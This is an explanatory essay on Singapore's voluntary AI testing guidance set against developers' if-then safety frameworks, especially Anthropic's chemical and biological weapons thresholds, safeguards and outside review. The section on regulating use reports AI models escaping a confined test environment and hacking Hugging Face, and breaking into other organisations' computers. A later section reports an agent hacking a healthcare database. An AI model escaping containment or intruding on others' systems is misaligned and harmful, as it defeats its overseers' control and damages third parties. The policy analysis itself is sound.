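# Singapore's AI testing guidance and the safety frameworks of AI developers

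## How developer safety frameworks work, and who makes AI policy in Singapore

Safety frameworks are published policies that describe how AI developers will detect and handle severe risks from their own models. The leading developers base theirs on thresholds, which are stated levels of dangerous ability at which the company must act. Singapore's government has issued voluntary guidance on AI since 2019, built testing tools and brought scientists together to discuss research priorities. The question is whether it also adopted thresholds or used testing and shared research instead.

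### The six components of a framework

The policies cover frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time. They differ in length and vocabulary, but most of them come apart into the same six components:

- a risk domain, the kind of severe harm the company is watching for, such as biological weapons or cyberattack;
- a threshold, the level of ability (or of risk) at which the company must act;
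- an evaluation, the tests and judgements by which the company decides whether a model has reached that level;
- a required response, usually a set of safeguards on how people can use the model and on who could steal it;
- a condition for delay or halt, which covers the case where the safeguards are not ready or not good enough;
- an outside check, some way for people who do not work for the company to examine its conclusions.

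An if-then commitment pairs a threshold with a required response: if a model reaches the stated level, a named safeguard, delay or halt follows. There are two types of threshold. A capability threshold concerns what the model can do, while a risk threshold concerns how much harm is likely given its safeguards and actual use. A very capable model with very good safeguards might therefore stay under a risk threshold.

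### One framework worked through: Anthropic's weapons thresholds

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has the longest-running framework of this kind. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December.

The policy has four risk thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that might sabotage the high-stakes work people rely on them for, and one concerns AI that automates research, especially AI research. There is no threshold for cyberattacks, so no level of hacking skill would cause a model to cross one. Anthropic still tests for this skill and publishes the results.

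The weapons domain has a lower and a higher threshold, which Anthropic's technical reports label CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 concerns existing weapons. Anthropic says a model reaches it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns novel weapons with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. A model reaches it if it can replace the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. The policy gives the example of a well-resourced team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. With only the best AI of 2023, the team would have had to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists to design, test, formulate and disseminate the agent. The model crosses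 the threshold if the team could do all this with the model in place of the specialist.

CB-1 is therefore about enabling more people to do something already known, and CB-2 is about removing the main obstacle to doing something new. Neither definition sets a test score as its threshold. "Significantly help" and "functionally substitute" describe real-world situations, so someone has to argue from test results that a model would create them.

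That argument is the evaluation component, the least specific part of the framework. Anthropic states in the policy that it cannot specify in great detail beforehand which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. It used prespecified tests until October 2024, when it replaced them with an affirmative case that a model is sufficiently far from the threshold. Anthropic explained that its most accurate tests changed too often to fix in advance, and that predefined tests could miss new risks or trigger too early.

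Two recent decisions show how this works. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical report released with the model on 22 September, records that the company treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2 capabilities. Anthropic based the CB-2 decision on a comparison with an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the tests, and it did not improve on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2 in the earlier model. Because the decision relies on the earlier judgement about Mythos 5.1, it is probably wrong if that judgement was wrong.

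In November 2026 the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, its most capable released model, had also not crossed CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), quotes the main evidence from the model's system card. Participants used the model on one of two scenarios, about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths, and graders scored their work. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of the 16 in the rare-earth scenario said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for submissions made with Opus 5.5. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited literature that was only superficially relevant and overrated the novelty of minor variations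 on existing work.

Saving a team of specialists three weeks is a large effect, and the saving nearly doubled between two models released within two months of each other, but a feasibility score of 3 out of 10 is still a long way from replacing a world-leading weapons designer. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision but points out that nobody outside the company can tell what higher score would have reversed it, and calls such marginal assessments "a function of vibes". He also doubts that the method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in capability. His criticism seems right, if limited, and Anthropic has conceded part of it. In the system card for an earlier model, Mythos 5, Anthropic called its finding that the model fell short of CB-2 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and added that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced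 attackers. Anthropic reached the same judgement for Mythos 5.1, again "with some uncertainty".

#### What happens when a model crosses

For CB-1, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, named after the third of its "AI Safety Levels". These include classifiers (separate programs that screen conversations for dangerous content) at least as robust as the company's first generation. They also include controls on which trusted users may work without those classifiers, red teaming (people or programs trying to make the system misbehave), payments to outsiders who find ways around the safeguards, and security measures against theft of the model.

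For CB-2, Anthropic promises protections that are at least as strong and apply to a wider set of uses. It also promises to identify the most worrying routes to a novel weapon, write policy recommendations for detecting and responding to them early, and share these with policymakers. The policy also lists more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to meet on its own. Under these recommendations, a developer at CB-2 should be able to make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This would probably mean security at around the fourth of the five levels defined by the research organisation RAND. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research institute the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), notes that earlier versions of the policy presented some of these recommendations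 as unilateral commitments.

In practice, Anthropic has applied safeguards before a model reached the threshold for them. It released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, although it judged Opus 5.5 to be below CB-2. A developer can also release one model as two products with different safeguards and access rules. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial work in biomedicine or cybersecurity must apply for Mythos. These measures constrain the company less than they may seem to, since it can also withdraw safeguards that it applied early and voluntarily. Still, a reader who looks only at whether a model has crossed a threshold will underestimate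 what the framework does.

The delay clauses in version 3.4 apply to "highly capable" models, a term Anthropic defines by its threshold for automated AI research. No clause requires Anthropic to delay a model because it has reached CB-1 or CB-2. A model meets the automated research threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, provided that automation is a plausible cause and further acceleration is likely.

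Even then, whether Anthropic delays depends on its competitors. If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards match theirs. Neither commitment covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless. Anthropic left this case out deliberately. In the policy's introduction, it argues that if careful developers paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace. Anthropic adds that it remains free to pause in any case and would strongly consider it, but it does not commit to doing so under specified conditions.

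*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of 10 November in which Anthropic determined that it had met the policy's AI-research threshold, based on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress. The system card for Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, had stated that the model did not meet the threshold. Zinner observes that both can be true, because the system card concerns one model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research. Whether a delay follows still depends on the evidence about competitors.

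#### Who checks the company's answer

Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body, are told afterwards. They must approve the decision only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose the risk anyway. The company publishes a redacted Risk Report every three to six months, and at least 200 employees see the full text.

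Anthropic must obtain a full external review only when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and redacts so much that an outside researcher could not judge its conclusions, though the Trust can ask for a review at any time. "Highly capable" again refers to AI research, so a report on a model that had crossed only the CB-2 threshold would not trigger the requirement. The written terms for reviewers are strict. Reviewers must have expertise in dangerous-capability evaluations and no financial interest in the company, and they must be given a nearly unredacted text and be free to publish criticism. In a separate yearly review, a third party checks only whether the company followed its own procedures.

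Outside organisations test models before release. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) lists Frontier Design and METR among those that tested that model. METR, a non-profit that measures what frontier models can do, had access for ten business days under an unpaid agreement that covered only AI research (METR, 2026). METR states that it did not set out to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. It drafted the summary of its testing, Anthropic had the chance to review and edit the text, and METR approved the final wording. METR (2026) describes the same drafting procedure for Mythos 5.2. These limits do not make the findings wrong, but they mean that METR's testing cannot serve as an outside check on the two weapons thresholds.

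Much of what the public knows about compliance therefore comes from the company. In October 2024, reviewing its first year under the policy, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some tests had not used basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing these lapses, but it was assessing its own compliance when it judged the risk from them to be minimal.

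### Where if-then commitments came from

Anthropic issued the first version of its policy on 19 September 2023. In 2026, Anthropic described the principle behind it as "conditional, or if-then, commitments", meaning that the company should introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft if a model exceeded certain capability levels. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The term "if-then commitments" spread during 2024. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other scientists used it in the journal *Science* that May, when they called on companies to state in advance what they would do if their systems showed particular dangerous abilities. Holden Karnofsky then explained it in detail in a September paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank.

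On 21 May 2024, at a summit of governments and companies in Seoul, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta, and companies from China, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, France and Canada. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025.

All six components appear in the Seoul text in some form. The signatories agreed to assess severe risks, set thresholds at which those risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how they would assess whether a model had reached those thresholds, and say what mitigations they would apply. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if mitigations could not keep its risks below the thresholds. These are risk thresholds in the sense given above, because they take safeguards into account.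 The outside check is the weakest of the six components, because companies only had to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and others took part in assessing the risks. The commitments are voluntary, and no government enforces them.

The 16 companies agreed to define their thresholds with input from trusted actors, including, as appropriate, their home governments. Under that wording, the US, Chinese or South Korean government could expect a say. None of the companies was based in Singapore, so its government would have to find another way to influence the thresholds.

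### Singapore's AI bodies and what they can compel

Singapore was early to AI governance. It began with the Model AI Governance Framework, voluntary guidance for organisations that deploy AI systems, which it published in January 2019 and followed with a second edition in January 2020. It released AI Verify, a testing framework and software toolkit, in May 2022. The 2024 Framework, which extended the guidance to generative AI, came out on 30 May 2024, nine days after the companies signed in Seoul.

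Four bodies do most of the work on AI policy in Singapore. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) sets national AI policy. It can propose legislation to Parliament, but so far it has governed general-purpose models through voluntary guidance. It has no general power to stop a developer from releasing one.

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the ministry's agency for promoting and regulating the digital sector, wrote or co-wrote most of the guidance. It can enforce licence conditions on telecoms and broadcasting companies, and the Personal Data Protection Commission, which is part of IMDA, can fine organisations that mishandle personal data. IMDA cannot require developers to adopt its AI guidance or run its tests.

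The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary that IMDA set up in June 2023, develops open-source testing tools with its members, which are technology companies and other users. It has no power to compel anyone, so companies use its tools by choice or because a customer has asked for evidence.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute (Singapore AISI) is the national body for AI safety research and evaluation. In May 2024, the government gave that role to the Digital Trust Centre, a research centre at Nanyang Technological University. The institute can test any publicly available model and run joint exercises with its counterparts abroad, but it cannot require a developer to hand over an unreleased model or internal test results.

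Some other government bodies do have binding powers. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, for instance, supervises banks and can impose requirements on how they manage risk, including risk from the AI they use. These powers cover a bank and its chatbot, but not the company that trained the underlying model.

That company is nearly always foreign. The most capable models come from American developers, and the strongest models that anyone can download and modify come largely from Chinese developers. Singapore also builds models. The best known are the SEA-LION family, which the national programme AI Singapore develops for Southeast Asian languages. AI Singapore trained the first generation from scratch, then turned to adapting open models from Meta, Google and Alibaba. SEA-LION is useful in the region, but nobody presents it as a rival to Claude or ChatGPT.

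Singapore therefore deals with safety frameworks mainly as a country where people deploy frontier models. Anthropic, a company in San Francisco, makes the decisions in the earlier example, such as whether Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2 and which users get the version with fewer safeguards. A deploying country could still name thresholds in its guidance, ask developers to explain how they meet them, or pass a law keeping a model out of local products until they do. It has more authority over application testing, the testing of finished products built on a model, because the banks, hospitals and agencies that deploy those products are within its jurisdiction.

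## The case for building tests before setting thresholds

Members of Singapore's Parliament have repeatedly asked when the government will make its voluntary AI guidance binding. On 8 May 2024 Razwana Begum Abdul Rahim asked whether the national AI strategy required companies to assess an AI system's risks before releasing it to the public. MCI (2024), the ministry that became MDDI two months later, pointed to its voluntary frameworks and AI Verify, and mentioned no such requirement. MDDI's fuller explanations since then, the updated strategy, and public remarks by Josephine Teo, the minister in charge, together make a case for developing tests first and deciding on binding rules later.

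### The reply to Alex Yeo

The central document is a written reply of 7 July 2026 to the MP Alex Yeo, who asked which risk factors or thresholds would determine when a high-risk AI deployment warranted regulation. He also asked whether the ministry would require meaningful human oversight of fully automated decisions that materially affect people, such as employment decisions.

MDDI (2026) answered that the need for regulation depends on three factors:

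- how people deploy the technology;
- the nature of the harm it may cause;
- whether existing measures deal with that harm effectively.

None of these is a capability level, and they are not really thresholds either, since MDDI did not say at what point on any of them its answer would change. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would presumably count under the nature of the harm, but MDDI did not say how much help would be too much, who would measure it or what would follow. Yeo had asked about deployments, so its answer about deployments was relevant, but MDDI did not directly answer his question about human oversight.

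MDDI did make one conditional promise, that if it finds existing measures inadequate and can design a suitable response, the government will put that response in place in good time. This is phrased as an if-then commitment, but the government decides whether the condition is met and does not specify the response in advance.

Yeo had based his question on a phrase from the Singapore government's *NAIS update*, the revision of the National AI Strategy published on 20 May 2026. The government wrote that it "will not hesitate to regulate or legislate where necessary and effective". It added that it had found it useful to test its assumptions first, through voluntary frameworks, capability-building programmes and guidance for particular sectors. It did not define "necessary" or "effective". On a natural reading, a law is necessary if current measures leave a serious harm uncovered, and effective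 if it would reduce that harm. Singapore could easily conclude that a law on foreign frontier models was necessary but doubt that it would be effective, because the developers could ignore it or withdraw their products.

On the same page of the strategy, the government says it is assessing the need for "horizontal AI legislation", meaning a law covering all sectors. Singapore currently has no law that directly regulates AI, according to JD Supra's *AI Watch*, which tracks AI regulation around the world.

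### Tests that cannot yet carry a legal line

A binding threshold needs a test that gives roughly the same answer whoever runs it. Otherwise two competent testers could disagree about whether a model was legal, and a developer could choose the more lenient one. A threshold set too low would also keep useful products off the market, and one set too high would give official approval to dangerous ones. Laws are slow to amend, so it makes sense to get the measurements right first.

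MDDI made a short version of this argument on 25 February 2026. After Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, xAI's chatbot, the MP Cai Yinzhou asked whether IMDA would mandate content filters and digital watermarks for high-risk tools, and how the ministry would audit models available in Singapore against its voluntary framework. MDDI replied that testing standards and technical solutions "are still developing" and that it would update its policies as these matured, but it did not describe any audit.

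Anthropic's experience supports the ministry's position. Even with full access to its own models, the company gave up prespecified tests and now relies on expert judgement. A Singapore ministry that tried to write "significantly help" into a statute would have the same trouble specifying tests in advance, with less information about the models.

Singapore writes numerical thresholds into law when it can measure the quantity. In October 2026, Parliament passed a law requiring a licence for any data centre with a critical IT load of at least 3 megawatts (CNA, *MPs back tighter data centre regulations but raise questions on competitiveness, sustainability*, 2026). Nobody can yet measure a model's usefulness to a weapons team the way an engineer can measure a data centre's load.

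But immature tests are a stronger reason to avoid fixed scores than to avoid thresholds. A government could describe the unacceptable ability in words and require the developer to argue, with evidence, that its model lacks it. Anthropic's policy works this way now. The government could also set a provisional threshold with a wide safety margin and revise it each year. Neither option requires a good test, though having one would be better.

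There is also no way to tell when the waiting should end, because MDDI has not said how closely testers would have to agree, or which standard would have to exist, before it considered the methods mature. Researchers could spend a year validating a test on one generation of models and find that developers had replaced that generation several times. A week after the reply to Yeo, Singapore's law minister, Edwin Tong, argued that the country's laws must keep pace with technologies nobody has invented yet, according to CNA's *Singapore laws must keep pace with technologies yet to be invented* (2026). He was speaking about legislation in general, and his examples were laws on fake news and cybercrime, so he was not contradicting MDDI about AI. Still, it is hard to see how a government can legislate for uninvented technologies if it must first have mature tests for them.

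### Laws that already apply

MDDI's second argument is that much of the harm people fear from AI is already illegal. On 14 October 2025, the MP Andre Low asked for its specific plan to regulate the high-risk capabilities of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for a user with little supervision. MDDI (2025) replied that many of the risks from agents are "extensions of existing challenges", and listed the Personal Data Protection Act, the Workplace Fairness Act, the Broadcasting Act and guidelines for healthcare, finance and law.

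The reply to Yeo contains the best examples. An employer that uses AI to choose staff must still meet the fair-hiring requirements of the forthcoming Workplace Fairness Act. Police can use the Online Criminal Harms Act to disrupt scams whether a person or a program wrote the messages. When the government decided that its laws did not adequately cover digitally manipulated images of election candidates, it passed a narrow amendment. *Singapore's Twin Engine Approach to AI Regulation*, a newspaper commentary on the site Magzter, describes the same preference for using existing laws and updating them where they prove inadequate.

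The argument is strong for harms like these. The laws already apply, officials who know the sector enforce them, and enforcement doesn't require an agreed definition of AI. A rejected job applicant also has the same complaint whether the decision came from a manager or a model.

It is much weaker for the harms that safety frameworks deal with. None of the laws MDDI listed would let Singapore stop a developer in California from releasing a model or make it hand over its test results. When Singapore wanted more information about AI risks in October 2026, the coordinating minister for national security, K Shanmugam, asked the major technology firms for full transparency. CNA's *Singapore asks major tech firms for full transparency, quicker information-sharing* (2026) quotes him saying they had generally shown "an attitude of cooperation". That attitude is useful, but it could change more easily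 than a law.

Cai raised a different gap on 7 May 2026. Large language models produce their outputs partly by chance, so one might cause serious harm even after everyone involved had taken reasonable precautions. He asked whether the ministry was considering strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if nobody proves it was careless. MDDI replied the same day, accepting that such risks may persist and saying the courts could apply tort and contract law. Negligence, the main part of tort law for accidents, would probably not help, because a claimant has to show a lack of reasonable care, and in Cai's example everyone had taken reasonable care. MDDI seems to have recognised this difficulty, as it said it shared his concerns and would study whether there were "accountability gaps" that needed new legal measures.

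MDDI's description of agents is also in some tension with its minister's. MDDI called many agent risks extensions of old ones, and in May 2026 it described AI-enabled cyber risk as an amplification of an existing risk. At an IBM event on 21 July, however, Teo said that the errors and safety issues that arise from agents are "honestly not completely well understood" (Young, 2026, *Risks of autonomous AI agents not yet fully understood*). According to Fintech News Singapore, she also said that existing risk frameworks mostly assumed a human would stay involved in decisions, and that it would be "quite a long time" before anyone appreciated the full range of problems. Both descriptions could be partly right, but if the new errors are not well understood, nobody can be confident that the old laws cover them.

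### Regulating the use instead of the model

The same model can summarise a bank's meeting minutes and advise a patient. Advising a patient is far riskier, but a rule about the model would treat both uses alike. This is why two of MDDI's three factors concern deployment and harm. The strategy also says that healthcare, finance, transport and critical infrastructure each need their own expertise. A rule about use still applies when a company replaces the model behind its product, which may happen several times a year.

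The British government shares this view. In December 2025 a minister told Parliament that the government wanted to regulate the vast majority of AI "at the point of use", where action is most feasible, according to a transcript on the website Parallel Parliament (2025). Feasibility matters even more for Singapore, which has so little power over the companies that make frontier models.

The approach works poorly when a harm has no deployer. Lee Li Ying (2026), in *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*, describes several recent cases. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped from a confined testing environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. Two months later Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into other organisations' computers four times during cybersecurity tests. No bank or hospital was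 using these models at the time, so a rule for banks and hospitals would have made no difference. A criminal who downloads an open model and runs it at home is technically a deployer, but he is unlikely to consult the guidance.

On 4 June 2026, a member of the House of Lords took up this point, asking the British government to consider regulation at the point of development as well as use, and to mandate testing before release (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The two British positions are closer than they look, because "the vast majority" allows for exceptions, and a handful of the most capable models would be the obvious ones. MDDI's factors also allow for exceptions. If the nature of the harm is mass death, and no existing measure in Singapore could prevent it, then two of the three factors point towards a rule about the model itself. MDDI has not drawn that conclusion or explained why it would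 be wrong.

### Trust as a reason for companies to adopt AI

The government also wants more businesses to use AI, and it thinks this requires trust. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong has argued that Singapore's advantage lies in trusted governance and rapid deployment rather than in building frontier-scale models, according to MLex, a regulatory news service. The strategy describes most businesses worldwide as still experimenting with AI, with relatively few seeing company-wide returns. It sets a target of helping 10,000 smaller Singaporean firms get past that stage within three years.

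Testing could help in two ways. A hospital that has seen good independent evidence about a product has more reason to buy it. A company that joins a voluntary trial can let outsiders watch its system fail without admitting an offence, so everyone learns more from the failure. Under a strict legal threshold, companies might look less hard for failures or keep quiet about them. In *Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at HLP (AI)* (October 2025), Teo described a scheme in which government agencies try out Google's agents and share the lessons. She said that by watching systems behave and sometimes fail, "we learn what guardrails are truly needed".

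Ministers assert that testing speeds up adoption more than they demonstrate it, and a company may buy AI because it is cheap or because a rival has it. Test results can also lead people to trust the wrong thing. A customer who hears that a bank's chatbot passed its tests learns something about the chatbot but almost nothing about whether the underlying model could help someone make a weapon. A government that hopes to become an AI hub also has a commercial reason to conclude that voluntary measures are enough. The conclusion may still be true, but that commercial interest is a good reason to want the evidence made public.

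#### The comparison with civil aviation

Teo gave her most developed version of the trust argument in a LinkedIn post on 17 September 2026, five days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to advance their models more slowly. She used air travel to illustrate what it takes to make a technology safe enough to rely on. Passengers expect to arrive safely, she wrote, because of a "tremendous amount of effort" in manufacturing, maintenance, airports and airspace, and because of "hundreds, if not thousands of standards and regulations" (AsiaOne, *Josephine Teo moots AI safety regulation*, 2026). She argued that civil aviation would never have grown without such assurances. AI would need similar arrangements "in time to come", she wrote, but its safeguards were still taking shape and needed more research and testing.

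If the comparison with aviation holds, it supports binding rules at least as well as it supports testing. Aviation regulators publish guidance on how to test an aircraft, but they also must approve a design before an airliner can carry passengers, license pilots and airlines, and have the power to ground a fleet. In safety framework terms, aviation has a required response, a condition for halting and an outside check, all with the force of law.

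A country also doesn't have to build aeroplanes to use such powers. In March 2019, after two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, Singapore's aviation authority barred the aircraft from flying into or out of the country. It acted a day before the American regulator that had certified the design. Singapore has no comparable power over the AI models it imports.

Teo could reply that aviation did not start out this way. The United States began certifying aircraft under a 1926 law, more than twenty years after the first powered flight, and regulators learned much of what they know from accidents. On this view, AI is still in its early decades and the certificates will come later. This fits Teo's statement that the hard and practical work must begin now, which she described as testing, evaluation and guidance.

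Early air crashes killed the people on board and perhaps a few on the ground, and the rest of the industry could study the wreckage. But a comparable accident with AI might kill far more people, which is why safety frameworks exist. Regulators can also ground an aeroplane, whereas nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. According to CNA's *Existing safeguards by AI companies insufficient as models grow more capable* (2026), Teo herself warned on 2 October that malicious users can get round content filters, user checks and pre-release testing by switching to openly available models. This is a problem for thresholds too, because one developer's commitments do not bind developers that have made none.

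### How far the position has moved

Between October 2025 and September 2026, MPs asked versions of the same question, and most wanted to know what would trigger binding rules. In January 2026, the government issued voluntary guidance for AI agents. On 6 May 2026, Sylvia Lim asked what would turn it into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. MDDI named no trigger in its reply that day. It said the uses of agents and the right safeguards were still evolving, so it would monitor how sectors deployed agents and adjust the guidance as necessary.

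The three factors of 7 July were therefore an improvement, since MPs at least knew what the government would consider. But MDDI soon began using them as a stock answer. On 5 August Cai asked whether the ministry would make requirements mandatory for "high-consequence deployments", and its August 2026 reply referred him to the answer Yeo had received. On 8 September Cassandra Lee asked what would lead the government to require transparency from sensitive AI applications, such as those in healthcare or for children, and MDDI's September 2026 reply repeated the three factors.

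Then an OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian national healthcare database, the first known case of AI hacking a government network. On 7 October Tan Kiat How, the senior minister of state at MDDI, took questions in Parliament about Singapore's defences. Elysia Tan (2026), in *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*, quotes him as saying that the government was "reviewing how to adapt and strengthen" its existing safeguards, because agents act with more autonomy than earlier AI. MDDI had given Andre Low a nearly identical sentence a year earlier. The review had produced guidance in the meantime, but neither answer included an end date for it.

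The ministers' language did become more urgent that month. Teo called for several layers of defence, including stronger cybersecurity, human oversight and clear limits on AI (Chee, 2026, *Use AI to fight AI threats as part of Singapore’s multi-layered approach*). By 6 October the government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses (CNA, 2026, *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses*). Those safeguards might be binding, but they would still apply to uses, so they would be stricter rules of the kind MDDI already prefers and not a move towards capability thresholds.

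The government has not changed its order of work either. On 4 November the MP Tin Pei Ling proposed a national registry that would let people verify an AI agent's identity and permissions. Jasmin Lau, also a senior minister of state at MDDI, supported the aim. But according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026), the government would first work with industry and build on emerging standards, and then assess whether Singapore might eventually need a registry.

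## The case for tying tests to thresholds and required responses

People who favour thresholds mostly agree with MDDI that tests for dangerous abilities are immature, but they disagree with it about what to do in the meantime. They want developers and governments to decide before a test which result would be unacceptable and what response it will require, and then to improve the test and the rule together.

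Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop if-then commitments with METR in 2023, gives a worked example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). His "tripwire" is a model whose advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 per cent, of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. He imagines someone with a college education but no relevant expertise, and with perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend.

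If a model can do this, the developer may release it only in forms that reliably prevent even a determined user from getting the advice. It must also secure the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run it, well enough that terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should not release or even keep the model.

Anthropic's CB-1 threshold is similar but gives no budget, deadline or probability. Karnofsky's version shows that a threshold can contain numbers without being a test score, so testers can switch to a better test when they find one.

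### Why the response should come before the result

A voluntary testing programme does not oblige a developer to act on a test result. If a tester finds that a model can carry out most steps of a cyberattack, the developer can delay the release, add a filter, publish the finding and release the model anyway, or keep quiet. AIGI (2025), an AI governance research group at the University of Oxford, argues that defining an unacceptable level of risk "forces people to decide how much risk they will accept".

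Deciding on thresholds first also helps researchers choose their tests. Karnofsky points out that testers with a tripwire know they are trying to find out whether a model is close to it. The ideal experiment would ask novices to make a real weapon, some with the model and some without. Nobody can run that experiment, but researchers can use it as a guide for designing tests they can run. They can set laboratory tasks with a harmless pathogen that poses similar difficulties, or have a human expert stand in for the model over chat, to find the steps at which advice helps most. They can then turn those conversations into quick automated questions. Someone who starts with the quick questions has no good way of knowing which scores matter. This is probably the best reply to MDDI's order of work, because tests may take a very long time to mature if nobody has said what they are for.

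A company that waits for the test result before choosing its response also has to choose when it has already paid for the training, customers are waiting, and a rival may be about to release something better. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) recommend setting thresholds and planning safeguards before the final training run, when there is less commercial pressure to compromise. Most of them work at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk. They add that some safeguards, such as protection against theft, take a long time to build. A developer can estimate from earlier models which thresholds the next one is likely to cross, and start work early.

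There is some evidence that advance commitments have this effect. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that it had developed more accurate classifiers for weapons-related content because it needed them to meet the ASL-3 standard in its own policy. Anthropic was assessing its own policy, so the claim deserves some caution, but the company did build the classifiers and has used them since May 2025.

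Outsiders can also check whether a developer kept a promise more easily than whether it used good judgement. Campos and colleagues note that a developer with no stated limit on risk still has one, implied by its choice of safeguards, but that most outsiders cannot work out what it is. When a developer has published a threshold and a response, a journalist or an MP can ask why the promised safeguard is missing. This check is only partial, because they still depend on the developer for the test results.

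Karnofsky also makes the political argument that people who expect dangerous models soon and people who doubt they will ever arrive can accept the same commitment, since the doubters expect it to require little beyond the tests.

### How a test score leads to a safeguard

Campos and colleagues give the most detailed account of the link. It begins with a risk tolerance, the amount of harm that society is prepared to accept from AI, which they would express as a probability and a severity over a period of time. Developers then need two things they can measure:

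- a key risk indicator, which stands in for the danger, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks;
- a key control indicator, which stands in for the strength of the safeguards, such as how many users get round the model's refusals each month.

Each risk indicator has a matching control indicator. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach its own. If the developer can't achieve that, it must pause development until it can.

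Their fictional example uses Cybench, a benchmark built from hacking competitions. If a model reaches 60 per cent on Cybench, the developer must maintain the third of RAND's five security levels to keep the annual chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1 per cent. Frontier models have since scored well above 60 per cent, which shows how quickly a particular score can go out of date.

Estimating real-world damage from a test score is difficult. Campos and colleagues would break an attack into steps and ask experts to estimate the probability of each, using measurements where they exist. They suggest a Delphi survey, in which experts give estimates over several rounds and can revise them after seeing the others' answers. The survey could ask, for example, which task a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company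 by 10 percentage points. That task can then go into the benchmark, so that success on it corresponds to an estimated increase in real-world risk.

This example uses invented numbers to show how much misuse a model's safeguards must block. Let *n* be the number of serious attempts to misuse the model each year, *s* the share that would succeed with its full help, and *b* the share that the safeguards block completely. The expected number of successful attacks a year is *n* × *s* × (1 − *b*), which must not exceed the tolerated rate *T*. With 20 attempts a year and a success rate of 5 per cent, an unprotected model would lead to an average of one successful attack a year. If society will tolerate one in a hundred years, the safeguards must block 99 per cent of attempts. If the next model doubles the success rate, they must block 99.5 per cent.

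The tolerance and the model's ability together determine how good a developer's safeguards must be. Campos and colleagues observe that in practice the strength of the safeguards is often more or less fixed, because few exist for the worst risks, so the developer has to limit the model's abilities instead.

They think regulators should set the tolerance through a democratic process, as the Federal Aviation Administration does for American aircraft. Its limit for catastrophic failures is less than one per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying. Teo's comparison with aviation left out this limit. The standards and inspections she described are meant to keep aircraft within it, and Singapore has not stated an equivalent for AI.

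Nobody can yet fill in the AI version with real numbers. Campos and colleagues concede that current methods cannot rigorously show that a safeguard keeps risk below a given tolerance, and that researchers don't yet understand in detail how the harms would happen. MDDI would therefore be justified in refusing to put *s* or *b* into a statute. But if officials don't set a tolerance, the developer will decide how much risk is acceptable.

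### Rules in the European Union and California

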